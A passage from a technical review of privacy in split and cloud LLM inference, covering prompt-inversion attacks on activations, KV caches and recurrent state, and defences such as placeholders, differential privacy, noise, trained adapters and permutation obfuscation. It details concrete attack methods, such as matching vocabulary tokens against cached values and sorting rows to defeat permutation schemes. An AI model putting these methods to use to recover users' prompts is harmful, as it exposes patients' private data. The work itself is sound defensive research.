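| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, 80 layers | Yes | 20, 40, 60 | 92%, 90%, 88% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, 32 layers | Yes | 8, 16, 24, 32 | 83%, 69%, 75%, 56% |
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3-0.6B, half of each activation set to zero | Yes | 2, 5, 7 | 99.8%, 93%, 78% |
| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, 32 layers | No, but can send queries | 1, 17, 32 | 97%, 84%, 81% |
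| Cunningham | Mistral 7B, 32 layers | No | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 59%, 44%, 45%, 35% |

The last row, from *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026), is the most encouraging for a client. Running eight layers locally instead of two cut the share of tokens recovered from 59% to 35%. Each extra layer added only about 3 milliseconds per token, on a connection with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. Cunningham calls additional local layers the most effective defence measured.

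Cunningham describes these figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. The attacker was a small classifier, similar to Luo's, trained on only about 880 examples. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the training data covered less than 3% of it, and a classifier has little chance of recognising a token it has never seen. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that about 200 examples of each token were enough for a strong attack. Cunningham's test set was also small, so the results varied by about 10% between runs, which is why the result for six layers is no lower than for four. Cunningham also says the design assumes that the local layers are secret. If the clinic's server collected labelled examples from the answers it generates, three answers of 300 tokens would provide as many as this attacker had.

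Depth protects a prompt much less against an attacker who knows the weights. In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, recovery fell by less than four percentage points when the activation passed through 60 of the model's 80 layers instead of 20. Few phones could run even the first 20 layers of a model that size, and a client able to run 60 would have little need to offload the rest.

Part of the apparently stronger effect in Dong and colleagues' results comes from the attack. When an attacker adjusts embeddings directly, the gradients that guide each step grow as they pass back through the layers. At layer 8 of Llama-2, they reached about 10¹², too large for a stable search. Dong and colleagues solved this by writing each embedding as a combination of about 4,000 fixed directions from the model's embedding table and adjusting only the combination's bounded weights. With this method, recovery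 was better at layer 24 than at layer 16, which suggests that depth does not steadily remove information.

With better settings, long prompts such as patient histories were no safer than short questions. In the middle of Llama-3-8B, taking smaller steps and comparing vector directions raised the score for matched tokens to about 97% on the 25 longest prompts from a set of medical consultations. The longest prompt, at 4,112 tokens, scored 87%. With Qwen2.5 models, the score for long programming questions was about 99% after half the layers. The wrong tokens were often words with embeddings similar to the original's, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

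Fan and Wang measured the effect of depth only on activations in which the client had set half the values to zero, because the attack on unaltered activations was too strong to show differences. That attack still reached 99.8% precision after five layers of the same model. Their figures therefore suggest that depth makes deliberate damage to the activation more effective, but they do not measure the effect of depth alone. The next section examines how well noise, rounding and zeroing can protect the prompt.

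An attacker who knows the weights can also check a reconstructed prompt by running it through F and comparing the result with the recorded activation. If they match at every position, the reconstruction is almost certainly right. Otherwise, the attacker can see where it went wrong and try again with other settings. Recovery rates do not capture this advantage. An attacker who relies on a trained classifier has no such check and may not know which words are wrong. A researcher's failed attack shows only that one method failed with one set of settings, while a real attacker can keep the recording for years and use whichever method works best by then.

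Running a few more layers on the clinic's tablet takes little extra compute and may hinder an attacker who has neither the weights nor many examples. But if the model is open, the attacker can download the tablet's layers, so running more of them locally does not justify sending a patient's name.

### Text left behind in caches and recurrent state

The server keeps its KV cache for as long as the conversation may continue, so an attacker who breaks in after the nurse has finished typing can still copy it.

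A cache is as revealing as the activations it comes from. At each layer, the model computes a token's key and value by normalising the activation at that position and multiplying it by two fixed matrices. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore use the same matching as before, by running each possible token through the layers, computing its key and value, and checking which pair matches the stored one. Matching is easier in the first layer because no information from other tokens has reached it, so in most current models the value vector depends only on the token itself. The attacker can compute that vector once for every token in the vocabulary and look up the stored values in the resulting table.

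*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, KV-Cloak, which found that a provider holding the cache can recover the user's prompt from the cache of a single layer. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as one situation in which an attacker could use SipIt.

When one device reads a long document and streams the cache to another, as described earlier, the second device therefore receives something close to the document's text. In Federated Attention, the keys and values that the hospital sends for a patient's record depend, up to the first exchange, only on the hospital's own tokens, so a recipient with the model's weights could try the matching on them directly. This design avoids sending readable text, but it may not keep the record secret from the other participants.

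Deleting caches promptly limits what a later intruder can find. The server in Cunningham's system, for example, discards a session's cache after five minutes without activity. That does not help against a curious host, which can copy the cache while it is in use.

A KV cache grows with every token. To store less, some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super, replace it in some layers with a recurrent state, which is a fixed-size block of numbers. Each new token updates the whole block, and older information may fade or be overwritten. No row belongs to a particular token, so an attacker cannot match this state token by token the way SipIt does.

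Fu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a conversation's state to infer particular facts from an earlier private message, rather than recover its full text. These facts included which of several conditions applied, a secret word, the rules the assistant had to follow, and the writer's age. The attacker knew the model and trained on the states of other people's conversations, where the facts were known. The researchers then checked whether the attacker could predict the facts for new people better than someone who knew only how common each answer was.

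A small, noisy sample of the state was enough to predict several kinds of private fact. The same sample could be used to answer different questions, so an attacker who has copied part of a state can decide later what to look for. The information stayed in the state after the conversation moved on to public topics. To check that the model used it, Fu and colleagues swapped the recurrent states of two conversations that differed only in their private instructions and left the rest of the stored data unchanged. The swap shifted the model's later decisions, so the private instructions were affecting answers to questions that did not mention them.

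They also found traces outside the computer's memory. On a graphics card divided between several users, an account without special privileges could estimate a person's age from the whole card's power consumption while the model answered public requests. This required many repeated requests and calibration within the same session, and the conversations were artificial or came from a synthetic dataset. The attack is much weaker and more laborious than reading the state, but the observer did not see the text, the answers or the model's memory.

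These predictions reveal less than prompt inversion, which can return the whole question, but for the clinic a single fact may be the sensitive part. If the nurse asks about Marta Lindqvist's sertraline and then, in the same session, about the usual dose of ibuprofen, the state used for the second answer may still contain information about the first question. The operator cannot delete just the patient's details, because they are not stored in a separate entry. To be sure of removing them, the operator has to discard the entire state and start the next patient's session with a fresh one.

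## Sending less information: redaction, noise and compression

An attacker cannot recover text that the client never sends in any form. The clinic's tablet can process some questions itself and remove the patient's name from others before sending them. When the cloud model needs a word to answer the question, the client can only obscure it, by swapping words at random or altering the activations. This hinders some attacks more than others and usually makes the answers worse.

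### Answering on the device

The simplest protection is to send sensitive prompts only to the tablet's own model. Whoever controls the server then receives none of them, but the clinic has to accept the weaker answers of a small model.

Systems that choose between a local and a cloud model usually don't base the choice on privacy. Yuan and colleagues describe routers that estimate how hard a request is and weigh the quality of the answer against delay and price. In one of their experiments, a router that learned by trial and error divided conversations between Phi-3-mini, a small model on the device, and GPT-4o in the cloud. It matched the quality of sending everything to the cloud, with 35% less delay and 45% lower cost. Its training rewarded good answers and penalised delay and cost, but ignored privacy. Such a router might keep a question about opening hours on the tablet but send a hard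 question about a patient to the cloud.

In another method, the local model tries the task first and passes it on if its own reasoning looks unreliable. This could be worse for privacy, because a small model is most likely to be unsure about rare diseases and unusual drugs, which are also the details most likely to identify a patient.

The clinic should therefore check for sensitive content first, and use difficulty to route only the prompts that may leave the tablet. The check has to cover the whole conversation, because if the tablet answers a question about sertraline locally and then sends the next, harmless question to the cloud, it normally sends the earlier dialogue too, as context.

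### Replacing details with placeholders

If the local model is not good enough, the tablet can remove identifying details and send the rest. Yuan and colleagues describe designs that keep sensitive phrases on the device and replace them with typed placeholders, which show what kind of value is missing but not the value itself. The nurse's question becomes:

> Patient [PERSON_1] takes **sertraline**. May she take **ibuprofen**?

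The tablet records that [PERSON_1] stands for Marta Lindqvist. If the cloud model's answer mentions [PERSON_1], the tablet puts the name back before showing it to the nurse. The type shows the model that the missing value is a person's name, and the number distinguishes one person from another.

Placeholders also work when the client and server split a model by layers, because the tablet can replace the name before it computes any activations. Even an attacker who reconstructs the prompt perfectly then gets only "[PERSON_1]", although they may still guess the name from the context.

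The drug names are harder to remove. Sertraline belongs to a class of antidepressants called SSRIs and ibuprofen to a class of painkillers called NSAIDs, so the tablet could send the classes instead.

| What the tablet sends | What the server learns | Can the model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient [PERSON_1] takes sertraline. May she take ibuprofen? | An unnamed woman takes a particular antidepressant | Yes |
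| Patient [PERSON_1] takes an SSRI. May she take an NSAID? | An unnamed woman takes some antidepressant | Mostly, because the bleeding risk applies to both classes |
| Patient [PERSON_1] takes [DRUG_1]. May she take [DRUG_2]? | An unnamed woman takes one drug and may take another | No |

The second version gives away slightly less than the first, but the tablet needs enough medical knowledge to choose the right class.

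Real notes contain more than one name. Suppose the nurse writes:

> Patient **Marta Lindqvist**, who runs the bakery in Torsby, takes **sertraline**. Marta's knee hurts after Sunday's race. May she take **ibuprofen**?

A program that looks for full names will replace the first mention but may miss "Marta" in the second sentence. If it does, the server receives a first name, a town and an occupation. Even if the program catches both, a small town may have only one bakery, and anyone who knows the town can work out who runs it. The mention of the bakery contains no name, patient number or medical term, so a list of forbidden words would not catch it. The race is a further clue if the organisers published the runners' names.

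Yuan and colleagues point out that whether a phrase is sensitive depends on its context, so detection is inexact, and any sensitive phrase that is missed reaches the server as readable text. They call the resulting privacy best-effort rather than provable. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of sensitive phrases. If a program catches 98% of them and its misses are independent, it has an 18% chance of missing at least one in a note with ten sensitive phrases, and a 64% chance in a record with 50. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which anonymising text was not enough on its own to protect users.

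Reusing placeholders creates another risk. If [PERSON_1] means Marta all week, the server can combine everything the clinic asks about her, and one identifying phrase then links all of it to her. The tablet can avoid this by assigning new placeholders for each conversation.

### Replacing words at random

Instead of deciding which words are sensitive, the client can randomise all of them. Local differential privacy is a way to state how much this hides. A random procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any output y,

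P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = y].

The client adds the randomness itself, so no other party needs to see the original. The parameter ε limits how far an output can shift the odds between two inputs. If an attacker thinks "sertraline" and "ibuprofen" are equally likely, an output with ε = 1 can raise the probability of either one to at most 73%. With ε = 10, the odds can shift by a factor of about 22,000, enough to make the attacker nearly certain.

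The simplest procedure keeps the true word with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other words in the vocabulary at random. For a vocabulary of V words, it satisfies the definition when p = e^ε / (e^ε + V − 1). With 32,000 words, p is less than 0.01% at ε = 1 and rises to 0.5% at ε = 5, 41% at ε = 10 and 84% at ε = 12. A client that uses this procedure therefore sends either nonsense or text with a very weak privacy guarantee.

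Better procedures choose replacements with similar meanings. In one method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the client adds a random vector to a token's embedding and sends the token whose embedding is nearest to the result. The guarantee for this method replaces ε with η · d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the embeddings of the two words and η sets the strength. The method hides a word well among its close neighbours but poorly among unrelated words. "Sertraline" might become "fluoxetine", another antidepressant, which would still reveal roughly what the patient is being treated for. The cloud model would also answer a question about the wrong drug. These two drugs share the bleeding risk, but drugs with similar embeddings can have quite different interactions.

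InferDPT, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is designed to repair the answer on the client. The cloud model replies to the randomised text, and a local model combines that reply with the original question. This can help with writing tasks, but to correct a reply about the wrong drug, the tablet's model would need to be able to produce much of the answer itself.

A value of ε is hard to interpret unless we know what it covers. If x and x′ are single words, ε protects one word, and the guarantee for a whole 20-word prompt is only 20ε. A name that appears five times gives the attacker five noisy observations. Replacing words one for one also reveals the length of the prompt. The guarantee also doesn't limit what an attacker can infer from the surrounding words. Zhang and colleagues list attacks that hide each word of the altered prompt in turn and have a language model predict the original, or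 that ask GPT-4 to restore the text.

### Whether privacy must cost quality

Zhang and colleagues also prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem, which sets a minimum on the combined leakage and utility loss when a client randomises its prompts. They define leakage as how much more of the original prompt an attacker recovers from the protected prompt than from an unrelated one, and utility loss as the drop in average answer quality.

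Let P be the distribution of the original prompts' embeddings, P̃ that of the protected prompts and P̌ that of unrelated prompts. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The proof first shows that leakage is at least C₁ · TV(P̃, P̌) and that utility loss is at least C₂ · TV(P, P̃), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The direct distance from P to P̌ cannot be longer than the route through P̃, so

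(C₂/C₁) · leakage + utility loss ≥ C₂ · TV(P, P̌).

The right-hand side does not depend on the protection method. Moving the protected prompts further from the originals reduces leakage but makes the answers worse.

The theorem depends on the assumption that at least half of the protected prompts produce noticeably worse answers than the best possible prompt. That is plausible if the client randomises "sertraline", but false if the client only replaces "Marta Lindqvist" with a placeholder, because the answer does not depend on her name. The theorem therefore does not rule out removing irrelevant details without making the answers worse. It also does not apply to encryption, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because they study models that accept only readable prompts.

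### Noise and rounding

When participants split a model by layers, the client can alter the activations instead of the words. Qu and colleagues tested two simple defenses of this kind against their two-stage attack on Llama-65B. In one, every participant added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each activation value before sending it. In the other, every participant rounded its activations to 8 or 4 bits.

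They judged the damage by the perplexity of the generated text, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a second model. A perplexity of 14 means that, on average, the second model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Defence | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
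| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

Noise with σ = 0.1 made almost no difference, leaving 87.7% of tokens recoverable. Only 4-bit rounding gave substantial protection, cutting the share of fully recovered names from 66% to under 1%, but it made the model's text much worse. Developers can often round a model's weights to 4 bits with less harm because they can adjust the weights to compensate, but a participant in a shared chain cannot adjust layers that belong to someone else.

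Random noise gives so little protection because an attacker only has to tell one token from another. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of an activation's 4,096 numbers moves the activation by about 64σ. Suppose every wrong token would produce an activation 10σ away from the right one. The noise is more than six times as long as that gap, but it causes an error only if it moves the activation more than 5σ towards a wrong candidate. The probability of this is about 3 in 10 million for one candidate, and below 1% for 32,000 candidates together.

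Strong noise can ruin the answers without hiding the prompt. Fan and Wang had GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 4 under five levels of noise. At the strongest level, Falcon3-1B's answers to general questions averaged 0.5, yet 79% of the tokens in the attacker's reconstruction were correct.

In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) added noise at every client-side layer of Llama-2 7B, with the split after layer 4. With Laplace noise of scale 0.5, an attacker recovered 20% of tokens from medical text, down from 85%. But perplexity on that text rose from 17 to 16,316, which makes the model useless.

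Laplace noise is a standard way to achieve local differential privacy, but even noise of scale b = 0.5 would give a poor guarantee. If the client adds the noise to the transmitted activation, ε is Δ/b, where Δ is the largest possible sum of absolute differences between two activations. If two tokens' activations differ by just 0.1 in each of 4,096 positions, Δ is at least 409.6, so ε is more than 800.

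After rounding to 4 bits, a token's activation still takes up 16,384 bits, while 15 bits are enough to identify one token out of 32,000. Rounding is also predictable, so an attacker who knows the rule could compute the activation for each guess, round it the same way and look for an exact match. Defences that alter activations without randomness need to withstand this attack before a clinic relies on them.

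### Choosing which values to remove

A client can also set part of each activation to zero. The usual method zeroes the smallest numbers, which affects the answer least but also leaves an attacker most of the information. Fan and Wang's defence, PriPert, instead searches for the changes that most disrupt reconstruction for a given amount of alteration.

The method estimates how a change in the activation would shift the embeddings that an attacker reconstructs. One version adds noise in the direction that causes the largest shift. The version Fan and Wang used in their main tests ranks the activation's numbers by a similar estimate, keeps the top share and sets the rest to zero. This second version protected prompts better than the directed noise did, with answers of similar quality.

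The table shows results on the medical questions when the client zeroed half the numbers. Recovery is the share of correct tokens in the attacker's reconstruction, and quality is the rating from 0 to 4. For Qwen3-30B, the rating covers only accuracy and completeness.

| Model | Smallest numbers zeroed: recovery, quality | PriPert: recovery, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97%, 1.9 | 49%, 2.2 |
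| Falcon3-1B | 96%, 1.1 | 71%, 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98%, 1.8 | 54%, 2.6 |

PriPert did better on both measures for every model. The answers were still poor for medical use, with Qwen3-0.6B scoring only 1.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for completeness. PriPert also took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for adding noise, and would be slower on a tablet.

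Fan and Wang explain their approach with a perturbation amplification factor, or PAF, which they calculate for each layer. It should show how much a small change in the layer's output alters the input that an attacker infers from it. A high factor should mean that the layer is hard to invert. They define it as

PAF = E Σᵢ | ‖J‖ cos θᵢ / √(σᵢ + 1) |,

where J is the matrix of the layer's derivatives, σᵢ are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, and the angles θᵢ depend on the direction of a random change over which E averages.

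The formula can rank layers in the wrong order. If a layer multiplies a single number by 0.1, a change of 0.1 in its output means a change of 1 in its input, so the true amplification is 10, but the formula gives about 0.1. If the layer multiplies by 10 instead, the true amplification is 0.1, but the formula gives about 1.

An experiment by Fan and Wang supports the same conclusion. They bypassed one layer at a time and expected the attack to improve most when the bypassed layer had a high factor. That would produce a positive correlation between the factor and the attacker's success, but the correlations they report for four models are negative, ranging from −0.59 to −0.81. The factor therefore does not explain why PriPert works, and the evidence for the defence is the measured drop in recovery.

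That drop may not hold up against an attacker who adapts to the zeros. Fan and Wang argue that their attack already adapts because it compares only the directions of vectors, but zeroing a number can change the direction enough that a wrong guess scores higher than the right one. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4, 2) and the client sends (3, 0, 2). The right guess gives (3, 4, 2), whose cosine similarity to the sent vector is 0.67, while a wrong guess that gives (3, 0, 1) scores 0.96. If the attacker ignores the middle number in both vectors, only the right guess matches exactly.

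An attacker who knows the client's layers could use this comparison to test one token at a time. Zeroing half of a 4,096-number activation leaves 2,048 numbers unaltered for every token, far more than the attacker needs. Fan and Wang tested PriPert against their own attack and three earlier ones, but not against this token-by-token attack.

### Training the client to discard information

Noorbakhsh and colleagues train small modules, called privacy adapters, to remove information that identifies tokens while keeping what the cloud model needs. The client runs one adapter after each of its first four layers. Each adapter compresses a token's activation h from d numbers to r, then expands it back to d:

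G(h) = N(W_up · g(N(W_down · h))).

Here W_down is an r × d matrix, W_up is a d × r matrix, N normalises its input and g is a smooth nonlinear function. For Llama-2 7B, d is 4,096, and the narrowest adapters have r = 256. The expanded vector replaces the original activation, so everything the next layer receives has passed through this bottleneck.

During training, a separate classifier is used to identify each token from the protected activation at its position. The classifier gets three updates to improve its predictions, and then the adapters get one update to make those predictions worse. The same adapter update also trains the adapters to help the unchanged cloud layers predict the next token. A weight λ between 0 and 1 balances these two goals, with higher values favouring privacy.

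The aim is to reduce mutual information, which measures how much the activation A reveals about the prompt x:

I(A; x) = H(x) − H(x | A).

H(x) is the uncertainty about the prompt in bits, and H(x | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone sees A. If A determines x, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the mutual information is at its maximum.

Many adapters add a correction to an activation instead of replacing it, so the output is h + δ(h). Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that such a residual change removes no information if it is invertible. If δ(h) = 0.5h, for example, the server receives 1.5h and can divide by 1.5. More generally, suppose that for any two activations the corrections differ by at most a fraction L of the distance between the activations, with L below 1. Then

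‖(h₁ + δ(h₁)) − (h₂ + δ(h₂))‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖h₁ − h₂‖.

Different activations therefore always produce different outputs. The theorem does not cover random noise or extreme corrections such as δ(h) = −h, which turns every activation into zero.

Training a defence against one classifier can make that classifier fail without removing the information another attacker needs. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained residual adapters this way, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a new attacker trained on the finished adapters' output recovered more than 85% of tokens. Any defence trained this way should therefore at least be tested against an attacker trained from scratch on its final output.

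### Testing the theory behind the adapters

Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that the bottleneck, unlike a residual change, must lose information because it maps 4,096 numbers to 256. This is true if the input can be any vector, but real prompts are isolated points, and a compression can keep them distinct. For example, dropping the second coordinate maps many points in a plane to the same number but still separates (1, 2) from (3, 5). Nikolaou and colleagues argue that different prompts give different activations, relying on smooth operations and randomly initialised weights, both of which the adapters have. Their argument does not strictly cover how these adapters were trained, but it gives good reason to doubt that the bottleneck makes different prompts identical.

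They also derive a limit on exact recovery from the width of the bottleneck. For a prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, with b bits for each of the r numbers, it is

P(exact recovery) ≤ (n · r · b + 1) / (n · log₂ V).

For the clinic's 20-token question and a vocabulary of 32,000, the denominator is about 299. With r = 256 and one bit per number, the numerator is 5,121, so the limit is about 17. With 16-bit numbers, it is about 274. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, neither limit rules anything out. The limit would be meaningful only if r · b were below 15, which even a single 16-bit number exceeds. The formula also assumes that all prompts are equally likely, but an attacker knows that real prompts follow the patterns of ordinary language.

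Another step links the information about single tokens to the information about the whole prompt. The lemma states that

I(A; x) ≤ I(A; x₁) + … + I(A; xₙ).

If this were true, hiding every token separately would also hide the prompt. The lemma does not require the tokens to be independent, and its proof uses no property specific to language models. It should therefore hold for a prompt of two independent random bits with A = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

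| x₁ | x₂ | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Seeing A = 1 reveals nothing about x₁ or x₂ individually, because each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore zero. But A narrows the four possible prompts to two, so I(A; x) is one bit, and the lemma fails because 1 is not ≤ 0.

The proof wrongly assumes that once A is known, learning the earlier tokens cannot reduce the uncertainty about the next one. In the example, an attacker who knows A and x₁ can calculate x₂. Requiring independent tokens would not repair the lemma, since the bits in the example are already independent. Some activations might satisfy the inequality, but the proof does not establish this.

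The mistake matters because the strongest attacks recover a prompt from left to right, using the tokens they have already found. The classifier that trains the adapters examines each position separately, so it cannot use earlier tokens in this way. Noorbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave training against such an attacker to future work.

### What the adapters achieved in tests

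The measurements do not depend on these proofs. Noorbakhsh and colleagues count as sensitive every token outside a list of 118 common words and punctuation marks, and report a reduction of 15 to 35 percentage points in the recovery of these tokens. With r = 512 on Llama-2 7B, recovery fell from 85–89% at λ = 0.1 to 54–58% at λ = 0.9. In the detailed results, the 35-point figure is the largest gap between recovery of common and sensitive tokens at λ = 0.9. On medical text, that setting raised the model's perplexity from 26 to 81.

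The adapters add little delay. They increased the time for a 64-token input by 5.6% to 8.4%, with a small Jetson computer as the client and a desktop graphics card as the server.

The scoring counted some tokens as protected even though the attacker had recovered their meaning. In one example, the original question asked about "patients with Gangrene", and the attacker recovered "What information do you have for individuals with gangrene?" The scoring counted both "individuals" and "gangrene" as attacker failures, the second only because it wasn't capitalized. In the clinic, the same rule would count "Sertraline" as hidden if the attacker had read "sertraline".

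The gap between the adapters and simple noise is also smaller than it first appears. The paper's comparison of defences reports that a fresh attacker recovers about 51% of tokens from the adapters on all three kinds of text. In the detailed results, those figures belong to the classifier used in training, and the fresh attacker recovers more. The table uses the fresh attacker's figures. Each cell gives the share of tokens recovered and the model's perplexity.

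| Defence on Llama-2 7B | Airline reviews | Medical text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88%, 33 | 85%, 17 | 95%, 10 |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 65%, 75 | 61%, 32 | 86%, 17 |
| Adapters, r = 256, λ = 0.5 | 63%, 90 | 54%, 60 | 54%, 12 |

On legal text, the adapters protect far more than noise does and degrade the model less. On airline reviews the two are nearly equal, and on medical text the adapters protect more but at almost twice the perplexity. Noise did worse in a second set of tests in the same paper, where a scale of 0.2 left 69% of the airline-review tokens recoverable at a perplexity of 299.

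These results show that the adapters hinder classifiers, including freshly trained ones, and the two-stage attack of Qu and colleagues, which recovered 47% to 48% of tokens from the airline reviews and medical text at the setting in the table. That attack shortlists at most 20 candidates for each position, so it can miss the right token. The results do not cover an attacker who tests the whole vocabulary at each position. Noorbakhsh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the adapters' weights, so the attacker could run every candidate through the client's four layers and adapters. Their prompts had at most 32 tokens, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 this would take at most about a million trials. The adapters add no randomness, so the right token would reproduce the observed activation almost exactly, and the attack would fail only if wrong tokens matched it as closely. Until someone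 runs this test, the clinic should not rely on adapters to hide a name that the tablet could replace with a placeholder.

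## Hiding activations with secret permutations and rotations

Noise, rounding and zeroing damage the activation and so make the answer worse. A client can instead scramble the activation in a secret way that it can undo exactly. If the server's weights are changed to match, the server can compute on the scrambled numbers and still get the right result. This method, called obfuscation, hides activations with secret permutations, rotations or mixing, but has no security proof based on a standard cryptographic assumption. It is fast and, in principle, leaves the answers unchanged. However, a server may be able to work out the prompt without undoing the scrambling.

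### How a model computes on scrambled numbers

Suppose a token's activation has two numbers, (2, 5), and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W with rows (1, 3) and (4, 2). The result is 2 × (1, 3) + 5 × (4, 2) = (22, 16). If the client swaps the two numbers and the server's copy of W has its two rows swapped, the result stays the same. The same is true if the client rotates the activation and the server's copy of W includes the inverse rotation. The rotation in the table uses a matrix R with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

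| Version | Activation the server receives | Rows of the server's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 5) | (1, 3) and (4, 2) | (22, 16) |
| Permuted | (5, 2) | (4, 2) and (1, 3) | (22, 16) |
| Rotated | (−2.8, 4.6) | (−2.6, 0.2) and (3.2, 3.6) | (22, 16) |

In general, for an activation a and any invertible matrix R,

(aR)(R⁻¹W) = aW.

The server holds only the product R⁻¹W. A real scheme would scramble the result too, so that the next layer also receives scrambled numbers.

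The secret must not be recoverable by comparing the changed weights with the originals. If only the rows of W are permuted, an attacker who knows W can match the rows and recover the permutation. Designers can make this harder by scrambling the columns as well, or prevent it by keeping either the original or the changed weights from the attacker. With an open model, only the changed weights can stay secret.

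Between matrix multiplications, a model applies nonlinear functions, many of which act on each number separately. The server can reorder the numbers before or after applying such a function and get the same result, but this doesn't hold for rotations. For example, suppose a rotation turns (2, 5) into (−2.8, 4.6). A function that replaces negative numbers with zero then gives (0, 4.6), and rotating that back gives (3.68, 2.76) instead of (2, 5). Rotations therefore suit steps such as attention, where the match between a query and a key stays the same if both are rotated in the same way.

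A computation is called equivariant if changing its input in a certain way changes its output in a matching way, and some developers sell obfuscation of this kind as "equivariant encryption". The name overstates the protection, because a permuted activation still contains the same numbers and a rotated one still has the same length (2² + 5² and 2.8² + 4.6² are both 29). Most of the attacks below use properties that the scrambling leaves unchanged.

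### The supporters' case

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets a user query a company's model without revealing the question or receiving the weights. It protects the matrix multiplications with secret sharing, which is very slow for nonlinear functions. For those functions, PermLLM shuffles the values and lets the user's device compute on them directly, without secret sharing.

With this approach, one layer of width 4,096 took 0.12 seconds on a fast connection between nearby cities, compared with 11 and 26 seconds for two systems that used cryptography throughout. A 6-billion-parameter model produced a token about every three seconds, and its output was identical to the unprotected model's.

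Protecting stored data can add even less overhead. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents KV-Cloak, which scrambles the KV cache before it leaves protected memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, KV-Cloak added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, about 0.45% of the time the model needed to read the prompt. Standard AES encryption added about three seconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as reading the prompt. KV-Cloak left the model's score on a broad knowledge test unchanged at 66.8%.

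The argument that such schemes are also safe usually rests on counting:

1. An observer sees only shuffled values.
2. To learn the original data, the observer must find the permutation.
3. Finding the permutation means trying the possibilities.
4. There are far too many possibilities to try.

Zheng and colleagues are right that 4,096 numbers have more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders and that 32 attention heads have more than 2¹¹⁷, but a large number of keys does not make a code secure. A newspaper cryptogram that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet readers can solve it by hand because the replacements for common letters appear just as often. Likewise, the number of permutations does not protect the data if an observer can read it without the permutation or find the permutation without guessing. Zheng and colleagues name their non-standard security assumption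 as the system's main limitation.

### Reading the prompt without the permutation

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observer does not need to know the permutation. The attack extends the matching method described earlier, which runs each possible token through the model and compares the result with the observed row. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), by the same authors, gives the details.

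If a scheme shuffles the numbers within a row, the attacker sorts the observed row and each candidate word's row before comparing them. Suppose the server receives (4, 3, 1), and the candidates "sertraline" and "ibuprofen" would produce (3, 1, 4) and (2, 7, 1). The observed row and the row for "sertraline" both sort to (1, 3, 4), while the row for "ibuprofen" sorts to (1, 2, 7), so the attacker picks "sertraline". The number of possible orders, six here and 4,096! for a full-sized activation, doesn't hinder the attack because sorting gives the same result for all of them.

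Shuffling the rows as well, so that the server doesn't know which token came first, adds little protection. Because attention is causal, exactly one row depends on only one token. The attacker looks for a token that matches any of the rows, removes that row, and then looks for a second token that matches one of the remaining rows when placed after the first. In the worst case, this takes no more runs of the model than matching unshuffled rows.

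Rounding differs slightly between machines, so the attacker accepts any guess that comes close enough. Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 web passages of up to 50 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at six depths in each model. With both rows and numbers shuffled, they recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the passages without error. A language model that suggested likely next words cut the guesses per token from half the vocabulary to about 100, so recovering an unshuffled passage took around two minutes.

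They apply these results to three published schemes. In STIP, a server runs permuted weights on permuted embeddings, so it has the access the attack requires. STIP withholds the original embedding table from the server, but many models reuse that table as their last layer, which the server holds in permuted form. A server without a permuted copy of the table could collect embeddings from repeated requests. Centaur adds secret sharing at some steps but still reveals permuted activations at others.

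The attack applies less directly to PermLLM. Thomas and colleagues conclude that any party receiving PermLLM's shuffled values can use the attack, but in PermLLM that party is the user, who wrote the prompt and does not have the model's weights. The attack refutes the argument that shuffled values are safe to reveal, but it does not show that PermLLM reveals prompts to the company. A system that used the same shuffling but revealed the values to a server with an open model would be fully exposed to the attack.

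The STIP and Centaur papers also argue that a permuted activation reveals very little, based on a theorem about distance correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. On average, a randomly transformed and permuted activation is less correlated with the original than a single number computed at random from the original. But even a single, weakly correlated number can be enough to identify a token, because the attacker can run the vocabulary through the model and look for the token that produces that number. Thomas and colleagues prove that if two activations are far enough apart to tell apart directly, their random one-number summaries will usually differ as well.

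### Splitting the tokens instead

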